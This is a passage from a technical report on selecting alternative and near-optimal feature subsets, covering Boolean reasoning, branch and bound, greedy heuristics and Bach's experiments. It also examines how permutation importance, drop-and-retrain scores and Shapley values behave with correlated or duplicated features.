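If all the features have a few discrete values, an analyst can write the problem as a logical formula. Pawlak and Skowron (2007), in *Rough sets and Boolean reasoning*, describe a method that looks for subsets that can tell apart any two training cases with different labels. Here is a small example:

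| Row | a | b | c | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rows 1 and 2 have different labels and differ in a and b, so the subset must contain a or b. Rows 1 and 3 also have different labels and differ in b and c, so it must contain b or c. Rows 2 and 3 have the same label, so they impose no condition. The formula is therefore

(a or b) and (b or c).

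Each part in brackets is called a clause. Feature b satisfies both clauses by itself. Without b, the subset needs a for one clause and c for the other. The minimal subsets are {b} and {a, c}, which share no features. A search for only the smallest subset would return {b} and miss {a, c}.

This is an instance of a general problem that *Approximate Denial Constraints* (2020) defines in terms of hitting sets. A hitting set for a family of sets contains at least one element from each set, and it is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a hitting set. In feature selection, each clause is a set in the family, and the minimal feature subsets are the minimal hitting sets.

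The clauses also show which features belong to every minimal subset. If two rows with different labels differ only in feature d, d forms a clause by itself, and every valid subset must contain it. If no clause consists of d alone, the other features together satisfy all the clauses, so at least one minimal subset lacks d. This is the training-table version of the result that the indispensable features are exactly the strongly relevant ones.

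*Finding Rough Set Reducts with SAT* (Jensen, Shen and Tuson, 2005) gives an example with eight rows and four features that produces eight different clauses. Any clause that contains all the features of a shorter one can be dropped, because satisfying the shorter clause also satisfies the longer one. This leaves only "b or c" and "d", so the minimal subsets are {b, d} and {c, d}.

Jensen and colleagues also merge features that appear in exactly the same clauses, since either can replace the other in any solution. Exact copies and exact negations of a feature always meet this condition. If a and f appear in the same clauses, and {a, d} is a minimal subset, then {f, d} is one too. Merging gives the solver fewer features to consider, and the analyst can restore the alternatives afterwards.

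Jensen and colleagues adapted a solver for logical formulas to find the smallest subset. On a dataset with 38 features and 6,534 clauses, the solver took 0.2 seconds to find a smallest subset but 116 seconds to verify that no smaller one existed. A standard greedy heuristic took 9.6 seconds and returned a larger subset than necessary. Most of an exact method's running time can therefore go to the proof, which an analyst who needs only one good subset may want to skip.

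Finding a smallest subset is NP-hard. Pawlak and Skowron note that the number of minimal subsets can grow exponentially with the number of features. The number of Markov boundaries also grows exponentially when every feature in a boundary has a copy.

The basic method also requires a subset to satisfy every clause. Pawlak and Skowron describe a relaxed version that requires only a chosen share of the clauses. In the three-row example, {a} satisfies one of the two clauses, so it is acceptable at a threshold of 50% but not at any higher one. The share of satisfied clauses plays the role of Q, though it measures how many pairs of training cases the subset distinguishes, not how accurately a model would predict.

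### Branch and bound for sparse linear models

Branch and bound can find all near-optimal subsets in a single search. It repeatedly divides the remaining subsets into those with a certain feature and those without it, and calculates a limit on how good the subsets in each branch could be. If the limit is too low, it discards the whole branch without examining its subsets.

With the six scores, a subset without the feature that scores 9 can reach at most 8 + 7 + 3 = 18. Once the search has found {9, 8, 7}, with a quality of 24, it can discard all ten of these subsets. Subsets that contain 9 but not 8 can reach at most 9 + 7 + 3 = 19. A search for the single best subset would discard this branch too, but a search for every subset within a tolerance of 5 has to keep it, because its cutoff is 24 − 5 = 19.

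*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, May 2026) applied this idea to sparse generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. The method minimises the training loss plus a penalty on large coefficients, with at most k non-zero coefficients. To calculate a limit for a branch, it lets the model select fractions of features, such as 40% of one and 60% of another. This easier problem has a solution at least as good as any real subset in the branch, so its loss is a lower limit for them all.

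To find only the best subset, the method discards a branch when the lower limit on its loss is no better than the lowest loss found so far. To collect near-optimal subsets, it discards a branch only when that limit exceeds (1 + ε) times the lowest loss, and it stores every subset within that threshold. Whenever the search finds a better subset, the threshold drops and the method removes stored subsets that no longer qualify. When no branches remain, the stored subsets are provably all those within the tolerance.

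That list may be too long to store, so the analyst can also limit it to the N best subsets. If the method reaches this limit, it is guaranteed to return the N best but may leave out other near-optimal subsets.

Liu and Lodi call the result a support-level Rashomon set, where a support is the set of features with non-zero coefficients. Under this report's definitions, it is a collection of near-optimal subsets, because it records only one model per subset.

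Graphics processors speed up the search by working on thousands of branches at once. On a simulated linear regression with 1,000 cases and 1,000 features, Liu and Lodi's method found the best ten features and proved them optimal in 24 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi took 31 minutes. Logistic regression took longer: 101 seconds with 16,000 cases and 16,000 features, and 72 minutes with 500 cases and 500 features. The smaller problem was slower because more subsets fit about equally well when there are fewer cases, so the search can discard fewer branches early. Even then, the method examined only 3.8 million branches, although there are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten features from 500. These times are for finding one best subset. Collecting near-optimal subsets takes more work because the search discards fewer branches.

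### A simulated feature and its neighbour

Liu and Lodi tested a method for collecting near-optimal subsets on simulated data with 1,000 cases and 1,000 features. Neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9, and features further apart were less correlated. Only ten features, spaced 100 apart, affected the yes-or-no target. The method collected the 1,000 best subsets of up to ten features, allowing a penalised loss up to 10% above the lowest.

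The features that appeared most often in these subsets closely matched the true ones. The main exception was feature 599, which appeared in place of feature 600. The two features received similar importance scores, and Liu and Lodi conclude that they are nearly interchangeable, which a single best subset would not have shown.

In the simulation, feature 600 affects the target and feature 599 does not. With unlimited data, the only Markov boundary would contain feature 600 and not feature 599, because feature 599 leaves 19% of the variance of feature 600 unexplained and adds nothing once feature 600 is known. So a model can rely heavily on feature 599, and feature 599 can be a good substitute for feature 600 in a study of 1,000 cases, even though it is neither necessary for the task nor a cause of the outcome. The near-optimal subsets show that the data barely distinguish the two features,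 but not which one affects the target.

How often a feature appears in such a list needs to be interpreted as carefully as how often it appears in a confidence set of models. If nine of the ten features are enough to come within the tolerance, the 991 subsets that add one other feature to those nine could nearly fill a list of 1,000.

Similar methods exist for decision trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents an algorithm that lists trees from best to worst and stops at a chosen tolerance or number of trees. The algorithm lists models rather than feature subsets, and many of the trees may use the same features, so an analyst has to extract the subsets afterwards. According to Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, computing the full set of good trees still takes immense memory and time, even when the trees are small. Their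 algorithm is much faster and usually recovers almost all of the set, but it doesn't guarantee completeness. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also surveys methods that calculate limits on properties of the set, such as how important a feature can be in any good model, without listing the models.

### What the guarantee covers

A solver's proof applies only to the stated objective on the training data. The subset may still predict poorly on new cases, because the training score of the best of many subsets usually overstates how well it predicts. For example, with 100 cases and 1,000 pure-noise features, the highest absolute correlation between a feature and the target will typically be about 0.33, and a solver can prove that no other feature does better.

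The three-row example has the same limitation. Both {b} and {a, c} classify every training row correctly, but they can disagree about new rows. If a new row has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, its value of b matches row 1, which gives label 0, while its values of a and c match row 2, which gives label 1. Pawlak and Skowron give an example with three cars, one of them dangerous. Speed alone separates the dangerous car from the others, but so does colour, since the dangerous car is the only blue one. Both are minimal subsets, and the data on these three cars give a solver no basis for choosing speed, the more sensible feature.

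The guarantee also requires the search to finish. Bach distinguishes four outcomes: the solver proves that a subset is optimal, proves that no valid subset exists, runs out of time with a valid subset but no proof, or runs out of time with nothing. A solver that stops early can still report how far its best subset might be from the optimum. On a drug-discovery dataset with 89,989 features, Gurobi reached its three-hour limit with a possible shortfall of 0.17% while choosing up to 45 of them. That is probably good enough for someone who needs one predictive subset, but it doesn't justify claiming that a list of near-optimal subsets is complete or that every near-optimal subset contains a certain feature.

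An analyst who uses a solver to list candidate subsets to test on separate cases should set a wider tolerance than the loss of accuracy they would finally accept. A subset that predicts well in general may happen to fit the training sample slightly worse than its competitors, and a narrower tolerance could exclude it.

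## Heuristic search, and how the methods compare in experiments

A solver's proof covers only the training score, so an analyst may do without it and use a heuristic, a faster search that usually finds good subsets but can miss the best ones. Bach tested two heuristics for quality measures that add up single-feature scores, and a third heuristic for measured accuracy.

### Keeping the best features and replacing the rest

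Greedy Replacement sorts the features by score and puts the same top features in every subset. Two subsets of size k may share at most (1 − τ)k features, so it keeps that many, rounded down. It fills the other places in each subset with the highest-scoring features that no earlier subset has used.

Suppose there are ten features, numbered from best to worst, with k = 5 and τ = 0.4. Two subsets may then share three features, and Greedy Replacement returns

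- {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}
- {1, 2, 3, 6, 7}
- {1, 2, 3, 8, 9}

Greedy Replacement stops there because a fourth subset would need two new features and only feature 10 is left. Other valid subsets exist, such as {1, 2, 4, 6, 8}, which shares exactly three features with each of the three subsets. But the method can't find them because it always keeps features 1, 2 and 3. In general, the first subset uses k features and each alternative uses ⌈τk⌉ new ones, so the number of alternatives, a, must satisfy k + a⌈τk⌉ ≤ n.

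If there are enough features and no score is negative, every subset has at least ⌊(1 − τ)k⌋/k of the best achievable quality, which is 3/5 in the example. The best unconstrained subset there is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. Features 1, 2 and 3 each score at least as high as features 4 and 5, so their scores add up to at least three-fifths of the total. Each alternative contains these three features and two others, which cannot lower its quality because no score is negative. No exact search can beat the best unconstrained subset, so the guarantee also holds relative to exact sequential search and both kinds of simultaneous search.

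Greedy Replacement often does much better than its guarantee. At τ = 1 the guarantee gives no useful bound, yet the method finds alternatives of the same quality as an exact sequential search, because both select features in order of score. The first alternative is also optimal at any τ. It may contain at most ⌊(1 − τ)k⌋ of the original features, so the best choice is to keep that many of the highest-scoring ones and add the next-best unused features.

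Greedy Replacement can fall short of the optimum as early as the second alternative. Take the scores 9, 8, 7, 3, 2 and 1 again, with k = 2, τ = 0.5 and two alternatives. An exact search returns {9, 8}, {9, 7} and {8, 7}, for a total quality of 17 + 16 + 15 = 48. Greedy Replacement returns {9, 8}, {9, 7} and {9, 3}, for a total of 17 + 16 + 12 = 45. This is 94% of the optimum, well above the guaranteed 50%.

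All three subsets found by Greedy Replacement contain the feature that scores 9, but only because the heuristic never removes it. The subset {8, 7} omits that feature and still scores 15 of a possible 17. A feature that appears in every subset Greedy Replacement lists is therefore not necessarily indispensable.

A heuristic also cannot make up for a poor quality measure. In the task with A, B, C and the copies A′ and B′, A and A′ have the two highest scores. With k = 3 and τ = 1/3, Greedy Replacement puts both in all three of its subsets, and an exact sequential search for the highest summed score would return the same three subsets.

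### Spreading the quality more evenly

Greedy Balancing uses the same features as Greedy Replacement but distributes them differently. After giving every subset the same top features, it goes down the list and adds each feature to whichever unfilled subset has the lowest total so far.

With the six scores, k = 3, τ = 0.5 and one alternative, the 9 goes into both subsets. The first subset then gets the 8 and the second gets the 7. The second now has the lower total, so it gets the 3 and the first gets the 2. The result is {9, 8, 2} and {9, 7, 3}, each with a quality of 19. Greedy Replacement returns {9, 8, 7} and {9, 3, 2}, with qualities of 24 and 14. The total is 38 either way, but here the worse subset's quality is 19 instead of 14.

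Because the total never changes, Greedy Balancing has the same guarantee for summed quality and the same possible losses. If there are too few features for all the alternatives the analyst asked for, it returns none, whereas Greedy Replacement returns as many as it can.

### Hill climbing with a solver's help

Both heuristics rely on adding up scores, so neither works when Q is the measured accuracy of a trained model. For that case, Bach uses hill climbing, which makes a small change to a subset and keeps the change if the quality improves. A small change can violate the limit on shared features, so a solver adjusts the rest of the subset:

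1. The solver finds any subset that satisfies the constraints.
2. The program picks two features and reverses the status of each, so that a selected feature must leave and an unselected one must enter.
3. The solver finds the subset closest to the current one that includes both reversals and satisfies the constraints.
4. The program trains a model on this subset. If its accuracy on held-out training cases is higher than before, the new subset becomes the current one and the search starts again from the first pair of features. Otherwise the program tries the next pair.

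For example, suppose the features are a to f, and the search is for a three-feature alternative to {a, b, c} that shares at most one feature with it. The current subset is {a, d, e}, and the program reverses the choices for b and d, adding b and removing d. The result, {a, b, e}, shares two features with {a, b, c}, which is one too many. The solver therefore returns {b, e, f}, the only three-feature subset that contains b, omits d and shares just one feature with {a, b, c}.

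Since two features can enter at once, the search can find a pair that is useful only in combination, such as the two coordinates in the example with four clumps. But hill climbing can still stop at a subset that can't be improved by reversing any two features, even though a much better subset exists further away.

Bach also limited each search to 1,000 solver calls, and finding the first subset took 661 calls on average. A table with 168 features has 14,028 pairs, so the search reaches the limit long before it has tried each pair once.

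### Resampling and clustering

Some analysts look for alternatives without limiting overlap, for example by running an ordinary selection method on many resamples of the cases and collecting the different subsets it returns. The breast-cancer gene lists, which changed from one group of patients to the next, show that such subsets can vary a lot. Bach describes a version that groups the collected subsets by similarity to obtain a few different ones. The analyst can then choose how many subsets to keep, but not how much they must differ.

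Resampling can find a subset only if the selection method picks it in at least one resample. A feature and its exact copy tie in every resample, so a method that breaks ties by column order will always pick whichever column comes first and never reveal the other. Near-optimal subsets also disappear from the results as the data grow. The two genes with true correlations of 0.40 and 0.35 often swap ranks in studies of 77 patients, but would almost never swap with 10,000. The weaker gene would then drop out of the results, although it predicts just as well as before.

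Another approach groups strongly correlated features into clusters and forms different subsets by picking one feature from each cluster in different ways. For a task with ten independent features and a copy of each, the clusters are the ten pairs, and the possible picks give all 1,024 Markov boundaries. Bach cites a study of energy systems that forms subsets this way, though its purpose was to reduce the number of features rather than to find alternatives.

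Clustering does badly on the earlier examples where pairwise correlations are a poor guide. It could group all twenty noisy measurements, or the January and February body weights, into one cluster and then keep only one feature when the model needs more than one. It also cannot show that {X1, X2} can replace {X3} when X3 = X1 xor X2.

### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of subsets, each written as a list of zeros and ones. In each round it favours the subsets with the highest fitness, combines parts of them into new subsets and changes a few entries at random. The population tends to fill with near-identical subsets, so some algorithms subtract a penalty for overlap from the fitness.

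Bach objects that such a penalty doesn't let the analyst decide how much overlap is acceptable. The six scores show why. Suppose the fitness of two subsets of three is their total quality minus a penalty p for each feature they share. The best total quality depends on the number of shared features:

| Shared features | Best pair | Total quality | Penalties for which this pair wins |
|---|---|---|---|
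| 3 | {9, 8, 7} twice | 48 | below 4 |
| 2 | {9, 8, 7}, {9, 8, 3} | 44 | 4 to 6 |
| 1 | {9, 8, 7}, {9, 3, 2} | 38 | 6 to 8 |
| 0 | {9, 8, 7}, {3, 2, 1} | 30 | above 8 |

An analyst who wants exactly one shared feature must choose a penalty between 6 and 8, but that range is hard to know without first solving the problem. If all the scores were ten times larger, the penalty would have to be too. A threshold τ avoids both problems because it limits the overlap directly.

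Several recent algorithms look for ties between feature subsets. *Locating Multiple Equivalent Feature Subsets in Feature Selection for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) searches for different subsets that have the same accuracy and the same number of features. *A Performance Investigation of Multimodal Multiobjective Optimization Algorithms* (2024) says such ties are useful in practice because the user can choose the subset whose features cost less to measure. Liu, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Feature selection based on multimodal multi-objective particle swarm optimization and prior information*, argue that conventional methods often overlook ties. Their algorithm uses filter scores to guide a particle swarm, a search in which many candidates move towards the best solutions found so far.

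In this literature, "equivalent" subsets have the same error rate on a finite sample, which is a much weaker condition than information equivalence. A sample of 100 cases allows only 101 different error rates, so subsets with different true accuracy will often tie in a small dataset. In a large dataset, a single extra mistake is enough to break a tie. A search for exact ties also leaves out most near-optimal subsets. *采用进化计算的高维多模态特征选择* ("High-dimensional multimodal feature selection using evolutionary computation") reports an average of only 2.53 equivalent subsets in tests on six datasets with many features.

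Other new algorithms encourage variety mainly to improve the search. *MOELIGA* (Vignolo and Gerard, 2026) lowers the fitness of candidates in crowded regions. Across 14 datasets, it found smaller subsets than 11 other methods, with similar or better accuracy. This is good evidence that it finds compact subsets, but size and accuracy don't show how much the subsets differ from one another.

The same problem affects the hypervolume, a common benchmark score that measures how well a collection of subsets covers the trade-off between low error and small size. In *A High-Dimensional Feature Selection Algorithm Based on Multiobjective Differential Evolution* (2025), the new algorithm reached a hypervolume of 0.915 on one dataset, versus 0.89 for the runner-up. But two subsets with the same error and size count as one point on that trade-off, so finding the second doesn't increase the hypervolume,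 even if the two share no features.

### Bach's experiment on 30 datasets

Bach tested alternative feature subsets on 30 two-class datasets, each with 106 to 9,822 cases and 15 to 168 features. He used five selection methods: summed mutual-information scores, summed importance scores from a decision tree, mRMR, FCBF and the hill-climbing wrapper. The subsets had five or ten features, and he tried every possible limit on their overlap. He searched for up to ten alternatives sequentially and up to five simultaneously.

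He evaluated them by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the cases into five parts and uses each part once as test data. Each time, he used the other four parts to select the subsets and train decision trees on them. He measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing and −1 for predictions that are always wrong.

Subsets scored lower on the selection objective when Bach asked for more alternatives or less overlap between them. The largest drop came between the original subset and the first alternative, and later alternatives were only slightly worse. When subsets of ten features only had to differ in one feature, the score hardly fell. The drop also tended to be smaller on datasets with more features, probably because they offered more substitutes.

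Test accuracy varied much less than the objective, and some alternatives had higher accuracy than the original subset. One reason is that accuracy and the objective were only weakly to moderately correlated. Another is that the trees did not need many features. For every method except FCBF, the median difference in accuracy between subsets of five and ten features was close to zero. A drop in the summed score may therefore reflect the loss of features that the trees did not need.

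However, the way Bach averaged the results makes the differences in accuracy look smaller than they are. He first rescaled accuracy so that −1 became 0 and guessing went from 0 to 0.5, then divided each value by the highest in the same search. If the original subset has an accuracy of 0.53 and an alternative has 0.43, the alternative has lost about a fifth of the original's advantage over guessing, but its normalised accuracy is 0.93. Guessing would get 0.65. A curve on this scale can therefore look nearly flat even when the loss in accuracy is large enough for many users to care about.

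Bach shifted the objectives of mRMR and the wrapper in the same way, and these objectives seemed to be among those that fell least. He suggests that the wrapper's results barely changed because its search is inexact. The shift probably also contributed.

### Speed and failed searches

The exact and heuristic searches differed far more in speed than in the quality of their results. The table shows averages for mutual-information scores, with five features per subset and one to five alternatives.

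| Search | Mean time | No valid subset | Time limit reached before a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, solver | 0.03 s | 4.9% | 0% |
| Simultaneous, highest total | 24.56 s | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| Simultaneous, best worst subset | 47.39 s | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Greedy Replacement | under 0.001 s | 9.2% | no proof attempted |
| Greedy Balancing | under 0.001 s | 9.2% | no proof attempted |

In the first three rows, the solver proved that no valid subset existed. The two heuristics failed more often because they stop when they run out of unused features, even if other combinations satisfy the constraints.

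The running time of simultaneous search grows quickly with the number of alternatives, which the average doesn't show. When the goal was the highest total, finding one alternative took 0.03 seconds and finding five took about two minutes. For mRMR, sequential search averaged 34 seconds and simultaneous search 189 seconds, and 67% of the simultaneous searches reached the time limit without a proof. The sequential wrapper took 53 seconds, much of it presumably spent training trees.

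Simultaneous search gained little from its extra time. It made the subsets more equal on the training objective, particularly when it maximised the quality of the worst one, but much of this advantage disappeared on test data. The subsets' average quality was about the same as with sequential search. When Bach asked for one alternative, Greedy Replacement and Greedy Balancing matched the solver's average training quality, apart from cases where the solver ran out of time. They fell further behind with each additional alternative, though the gap was smaller on test data.

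For summed scores at this scale, sequential solver search is therefore a sensible default, because it finds the best next subset in a fraction of a second. The heuristics make more sense when a table is too large for the solver or when an analyst has to repeat the search thousands of times.

FCBF in particular often had no valid subset, because many datasets don't have five or ten features that satisfy its rule against strongly dependent pairs. With subsets of five features, 75% of the sequential searches had no valid result, and across both subset sizes, 71% of cases lacked even an original subset. These datasets may still have good alternatives that don't meet FCBF's definition of a good subset.

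### Which datasets remain in the averages

Bach's main averages leave out searches that had no valid result, so the averages for later alternatives come from fewer datasets. This matters most when each subset has ten features and subsets cannot share features. The original subset and one alternative then need 20 features, and 27 of the 30 datasets have that many. A second alternative raises the requirement to 30 features, which only 13 datasets meet. Five datasets have enough features for a fifth alternative, and two have enough for a tenth.

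The average quality can therefore rise from one alternative to the next because a dataset with poor alternatives has dropped out, and Bach observed such increases. When he instead gave the missing subsets a quality of zero, average quality declined much more steeply. Neither average measures what most analysts would want to know, which is how much quality the next alternative would lose on a dataset that still has one. Comparing the same datasets at every step would come closer to measuring this.

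The datasets were also small by the standards of many applications. Breast-cancer studies, for example, measure thousands of genes, so they have far more possible substitutes but also more features that score well by chance. The smallest of Bach's datasets has only about 21 test cases in each of the five rounds, enough to detect only a large difference in accuracy between two subsets.

Nearly all the reported accuracies come from decision trees. Bach says that preliminary experiments with random forests and a nearest-neighbour method led to similar conclusions, but he doesn't report them in detail. A single tree often ignores some of the features it receives, so it may miss differences between subsets that a stronger model could use. The experiment supports the claim that many datasets have quite different feature subsets on which a tree performs similarly, but it doesn't establish that these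 subsets are near-optimal for every model or contain the same information.

### A case study with materials scientists

No domain experts examined the alternatives from the 30 datasets, so the experiment can't show whether they would make sense as explanations. Bach (2025) involved experts in a related study in *Leveraging Constraints for User-Centric Feature Selection*. The data came from simulations of an aluminium specimen under tension, with 14,903 cases and 130 usable features. The target described reactions between dislocations, line-like defects in a crystal.

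Here the constraints expressed hypotheses about the material rather than requiring a difference from an earlier subset. For instance, the scientists supposed that a model would need at most three of the six features describing plastic strain in different directions. Bach compared the best subset under each of 11 sets of constraints with the best subset without them, using the sum of the features' correlations with the target as Q. He also prevented any subset from containing two features whose correlation with each other was 0.8 or more.

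With subsets of five features, six of the 11 sets of constraints changed nothing, because the best subset already satisfied them. The strictest set, which combined six hypotheses, replaced three of the five features and lowered Q by 6.2%. With ten features, it replaced five and lowered Q by 13.8%. Several types of model predicted the target well in all these cases, and their accuracy varied only modestly.

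None of the hypotheses reduced predictive quality much, so Bach found no evidence against any of them. But this also meant that the scientists could learn little from predictive quality about which hypotheses were true. When a constraint excluded a feature from the best subset, another could replace it with little loss of quality, whether or not either feature had a physical effect on the reactions.

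## What importance scores from one trained model show

When two features can replace each other, the training algorithm has to divide the weight between them somehow, and the model's importance scores depend on how it does so. This is easiest to see with exact copies. Let X1 have mean 0 and variance 1, let X2 be an exact copy of X1, and let the target T be X1 plus noise. Now consider the models

f(X1, X2) = w·X1 + (1 − w)·X2,

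where w can be any number. Because X1 = X2 in every case, each of these models predicts exactly X1, whatever the value of w. They all have the same error, and no test set drawn from the same source can separate them.

### Scores for a pair of copies

The permutation importance of X1 is the increase in expected squared error when we replace its value in each case with the value X1* from another randomly chosen case. This changes the prediction by w(X1* − X1). Since X1* and X1 are independent and each has variance 1, their difference has variance 2, so the importance of X1 is 2w². The same calculation for X2 gives 2(1 − w)².

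Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that, for any linear model fitted by least squares, a feature's expected permutation importance is twice its squared coefficient times its variance. The feature's correlations with other features do not enter the formula.

Other scores treat the pair differently:

- **Shuffling the pair together** gives both features the values from the same other case. The prediction changes from X1 to X1*, so the error rises by 2 for every w. (The two columns have to move together. If each gets its own random order, the rise is 1 + w² + (1 − w)², which again depends on w.)
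- **Conditional permutation** replaces X1 only with values that could occur alongside the case's value of X2. There is only one such value, so nothing changes and the score is 0.
- **Drop-and-retrain importance** is also 0 for each feature, because a new model can use the other copy. If the analyst removes both, the best remaining prediction is the average of T, and the error rises by 1. Shuffling the pair costs twice as much because the old model still acts on the wrong value.

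| Score for (X1, X2) | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (8, 2) |
| Shuffling the pair together | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Drop-and-retrain | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Dropping both and retraining | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Permutation importance measures how much one trained model relies on each feature. With w = 1, the model uses only X1, so the scores of 2 for X1 and 0 for X2 are correct. Shuffling X1 and X2 together also measures the trained model's response, but the result is the same for every w because the shuffled cases still have X1 = X2, and all the models make the same predictions for such cases.

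Drop-and-retrain importance measures whether the task requires a feature when the other features are available. X1's score of 0 is therefore correct, because X2 can replace it. But a score of 0 can't distinguish a replaceable feature from a redundant one. The redundant x3 in the Rashomon Quartet would also score about 0, whereas here the task requires either X1 or X2. The analyst can discover this only by dropping both and retraining.

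Conditional permutation answers a question between these two. It keeps the model fixed, but measures only how much the model relies on information in X1 that is not in X2.

None of the scores shows whether T actually depends on X1 or X2. In the example, T depends on X1, but the data would be exactly the same if T depended on X2.

### How training methods settle the tie

All values of w fit the data equally well, so something other than the data determines which one the analyst gets. If the fitted coefficients are a for X1 and b for X2, the predictions depend only on a + b.

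Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to a² + b². For a given a + b, the penalty is smallest when a = b, so ridge regression always splits the weight equally. With a weak penalty, the permutation importances are about (0.5, 0.5).

The lasso's penalty is proportional to |a| + |b|. This rules out w = 2, whose coefficients of 2 and −1 give a sum of 3 instead of 1, but every division with no negative coefficient has the same penalty, so the result depends on the software. A common algorithm starts with all coefficients at zero and updates them one at a time. It gives the first column as much weight as the penalty allows. Giving the second column any weight would then reduce the error by less than it adds to the penalty, so its coefficient stays at zero. The scores are close to (2, 0), or to (0, 2) if the analyst swaps the columns.

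With gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, the starting weights determine which of the tied solutions the model reaches. In this linear model, each step changes a and b by the same amount, so their difference stays fixed. If the random starting weights are 0.3 and −0.1, training ends at 0.7 and 0.3, with permutation importances of 0.98 and 0.18. Another random seed would give different starting weights and therefore different scores.

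A random forest considers only a random selection of the features at each split. At some splits only one of the two copies, X1 or X2, is available, so over many trees both get a similar share. Even then, the scores depend on how the software calculates them. If half the trees in a forest use only X1, the other half use only X2, and each tree predicts X1 perfectly, then shuffling X1 and measuring the error of the whole forest gives X1 an importance of 0.5. Breiman's original measure instead averages the rise in error of each tree. The rise is 2 for half the trees and 0 for the others, so the importance is 1.

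Ordinary least squares can easily produce coefficients of 2 and −1 when two features are near-copies. Suppose X2 equals X1 plus a small independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in T has variance 1, and there are 100 cases. The standard error of X2's coefficient is then about 1, so a fit of (2, −1) is only one standard error from the true coefficients of (1, 0). The permutation importances from that fit are about 8 and 2, and an analyst might conclude from them that both features matter a great deal. However, dropping either feature and retraining would raise the expected error by at most about 0.01.

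Although the importance scores describe the lasso and ridge models correctly, a score of zero in a lasso model may reflect only the order of the columns, and two equal scores in a ridge model may reflect only the penalty.

### Does shuffling create impossible inputs?

The permutation scores in the table differ only because shuffling creates inputs that never occur in the data, where X1 and X2 are always equal. For a case with X1 = X2 = 3, all the models predict 3. If shuffling changes X2 to −3, the model with w = 1 still predicts 3, the one with w = 0.5 predicts 0 and the one with w = 2 predicts 9.

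The main objection to permutation importance is that shuffling one feature can create combinations of values that don't occur in the data, and the importance score then depends on the model's predictions for them. Hooker and Mentch (revised with Zhou, 2021) give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men.

One simulation used 2,000 cases with ten features and a target that was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9. In a linear model, all five ranked as equally important. In random forests and neural networks, the two correlated features ranked above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

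Hooker and Mentch attribute this to how the models extrapolate. Suppose the target depends only on x1, and x2 correlates with x1 at 0.9. Where there are training cases, the forest's predictions depend almost entirely on x1. But there are no cases with a high x1 and a low x2. For such an input, each tree returns an average of training cases from the nearest occupied region, and whether that region has high or low values of x1 depends on which feature the tree split on. The forest therefore responds to x2 in the empty regions, and shuffling x2 increases its error. With neural networks, the problem is instead that predictions in empty regions vary widely between training runs.

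The score correctly shows that the forest responds to x2 there, but it is misleading about how the forest treats real cases and about the task.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, by Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), gives a more drastic example. They fitted a linear regression with pairwise interaction terms to the Boston Housing data, which describe 506 areas by 13 features. The model explained about 92% of the variance on test data. Shuffling the feature ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the target is only 84, so the model did far worse on the shuffled data than if it had predicted the average price for every area. When they allowed only realistic changes to ZN, its importance score fell to 0.72, and two other features became the most important.

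Their restricted method works in four steps:

1. Convert each feature to a normal distribution by matching ranks.
2. Predict the feature of interest from the others.
3. Shuffle only the prediction errors among the cases and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the result to the original scale.

If the converted features jointly follow a normal distribution, the new cases have the same distribution as the real ones. The restriction made much less difference overall for a neural network and a random forest on the same housing data, so the damage from extrapolation depends heavily on the model.

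One good reply to the objection is that inputs that never occurred in training may occur later. If X1 and X2 are readings from two thermometers in the same place, they agree until one breaks. If the second thermometer fails, a model with w = 1 is unaffected, while a model with w = 2 makes large errors. Permutation importance reveals this difference in advance, whereas conditional permutation gives 0 for every w.

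The other reply is that restricted shuffling measures something else, namely what a feature contributes that the others do not. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the restricted score of a feature with a weight of 1 fell from 0.167 to 0.033 as its correlation with another feature rose from 0 to 0.9. A feature with half that weight scored 0.044. Borgonovo and colleagues call these values the ground truth, and they are for someone who wants to know that separate contribution. But changing the first feature by one unit still moves the prediction twice as far as changing the second by one unit.

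Hooker and Mentch recommend alternatives to the standard permutation measure that retrain the model or respect the dependence among features. Using these alternatives can change a practical conclusion. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high by a random forest's standard permutation measure but low when they shuffled temperature and trained a new forest, most likely because other features, such as the season, contain much of the same information. They also warn that all these alternatives give correlated features low scores. They think the most reliable check is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then retrain.

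### Shapley values and missing features

Many analysts use Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among the features. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Reveal the features of a case one at a time in random order, and record how much each one changes the expected prediction. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

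φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain feature i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The values for all the features add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

The difficulty is v(S), because a trained model needs a value for every feature. There are two common ways to fill in the missing ones:

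- The marginal version draws them from the whole dataset, independently of the known features. Some papers call it interventional.
- The conditional version draws them from the distribution they have given the known features. Some papers call it observational.

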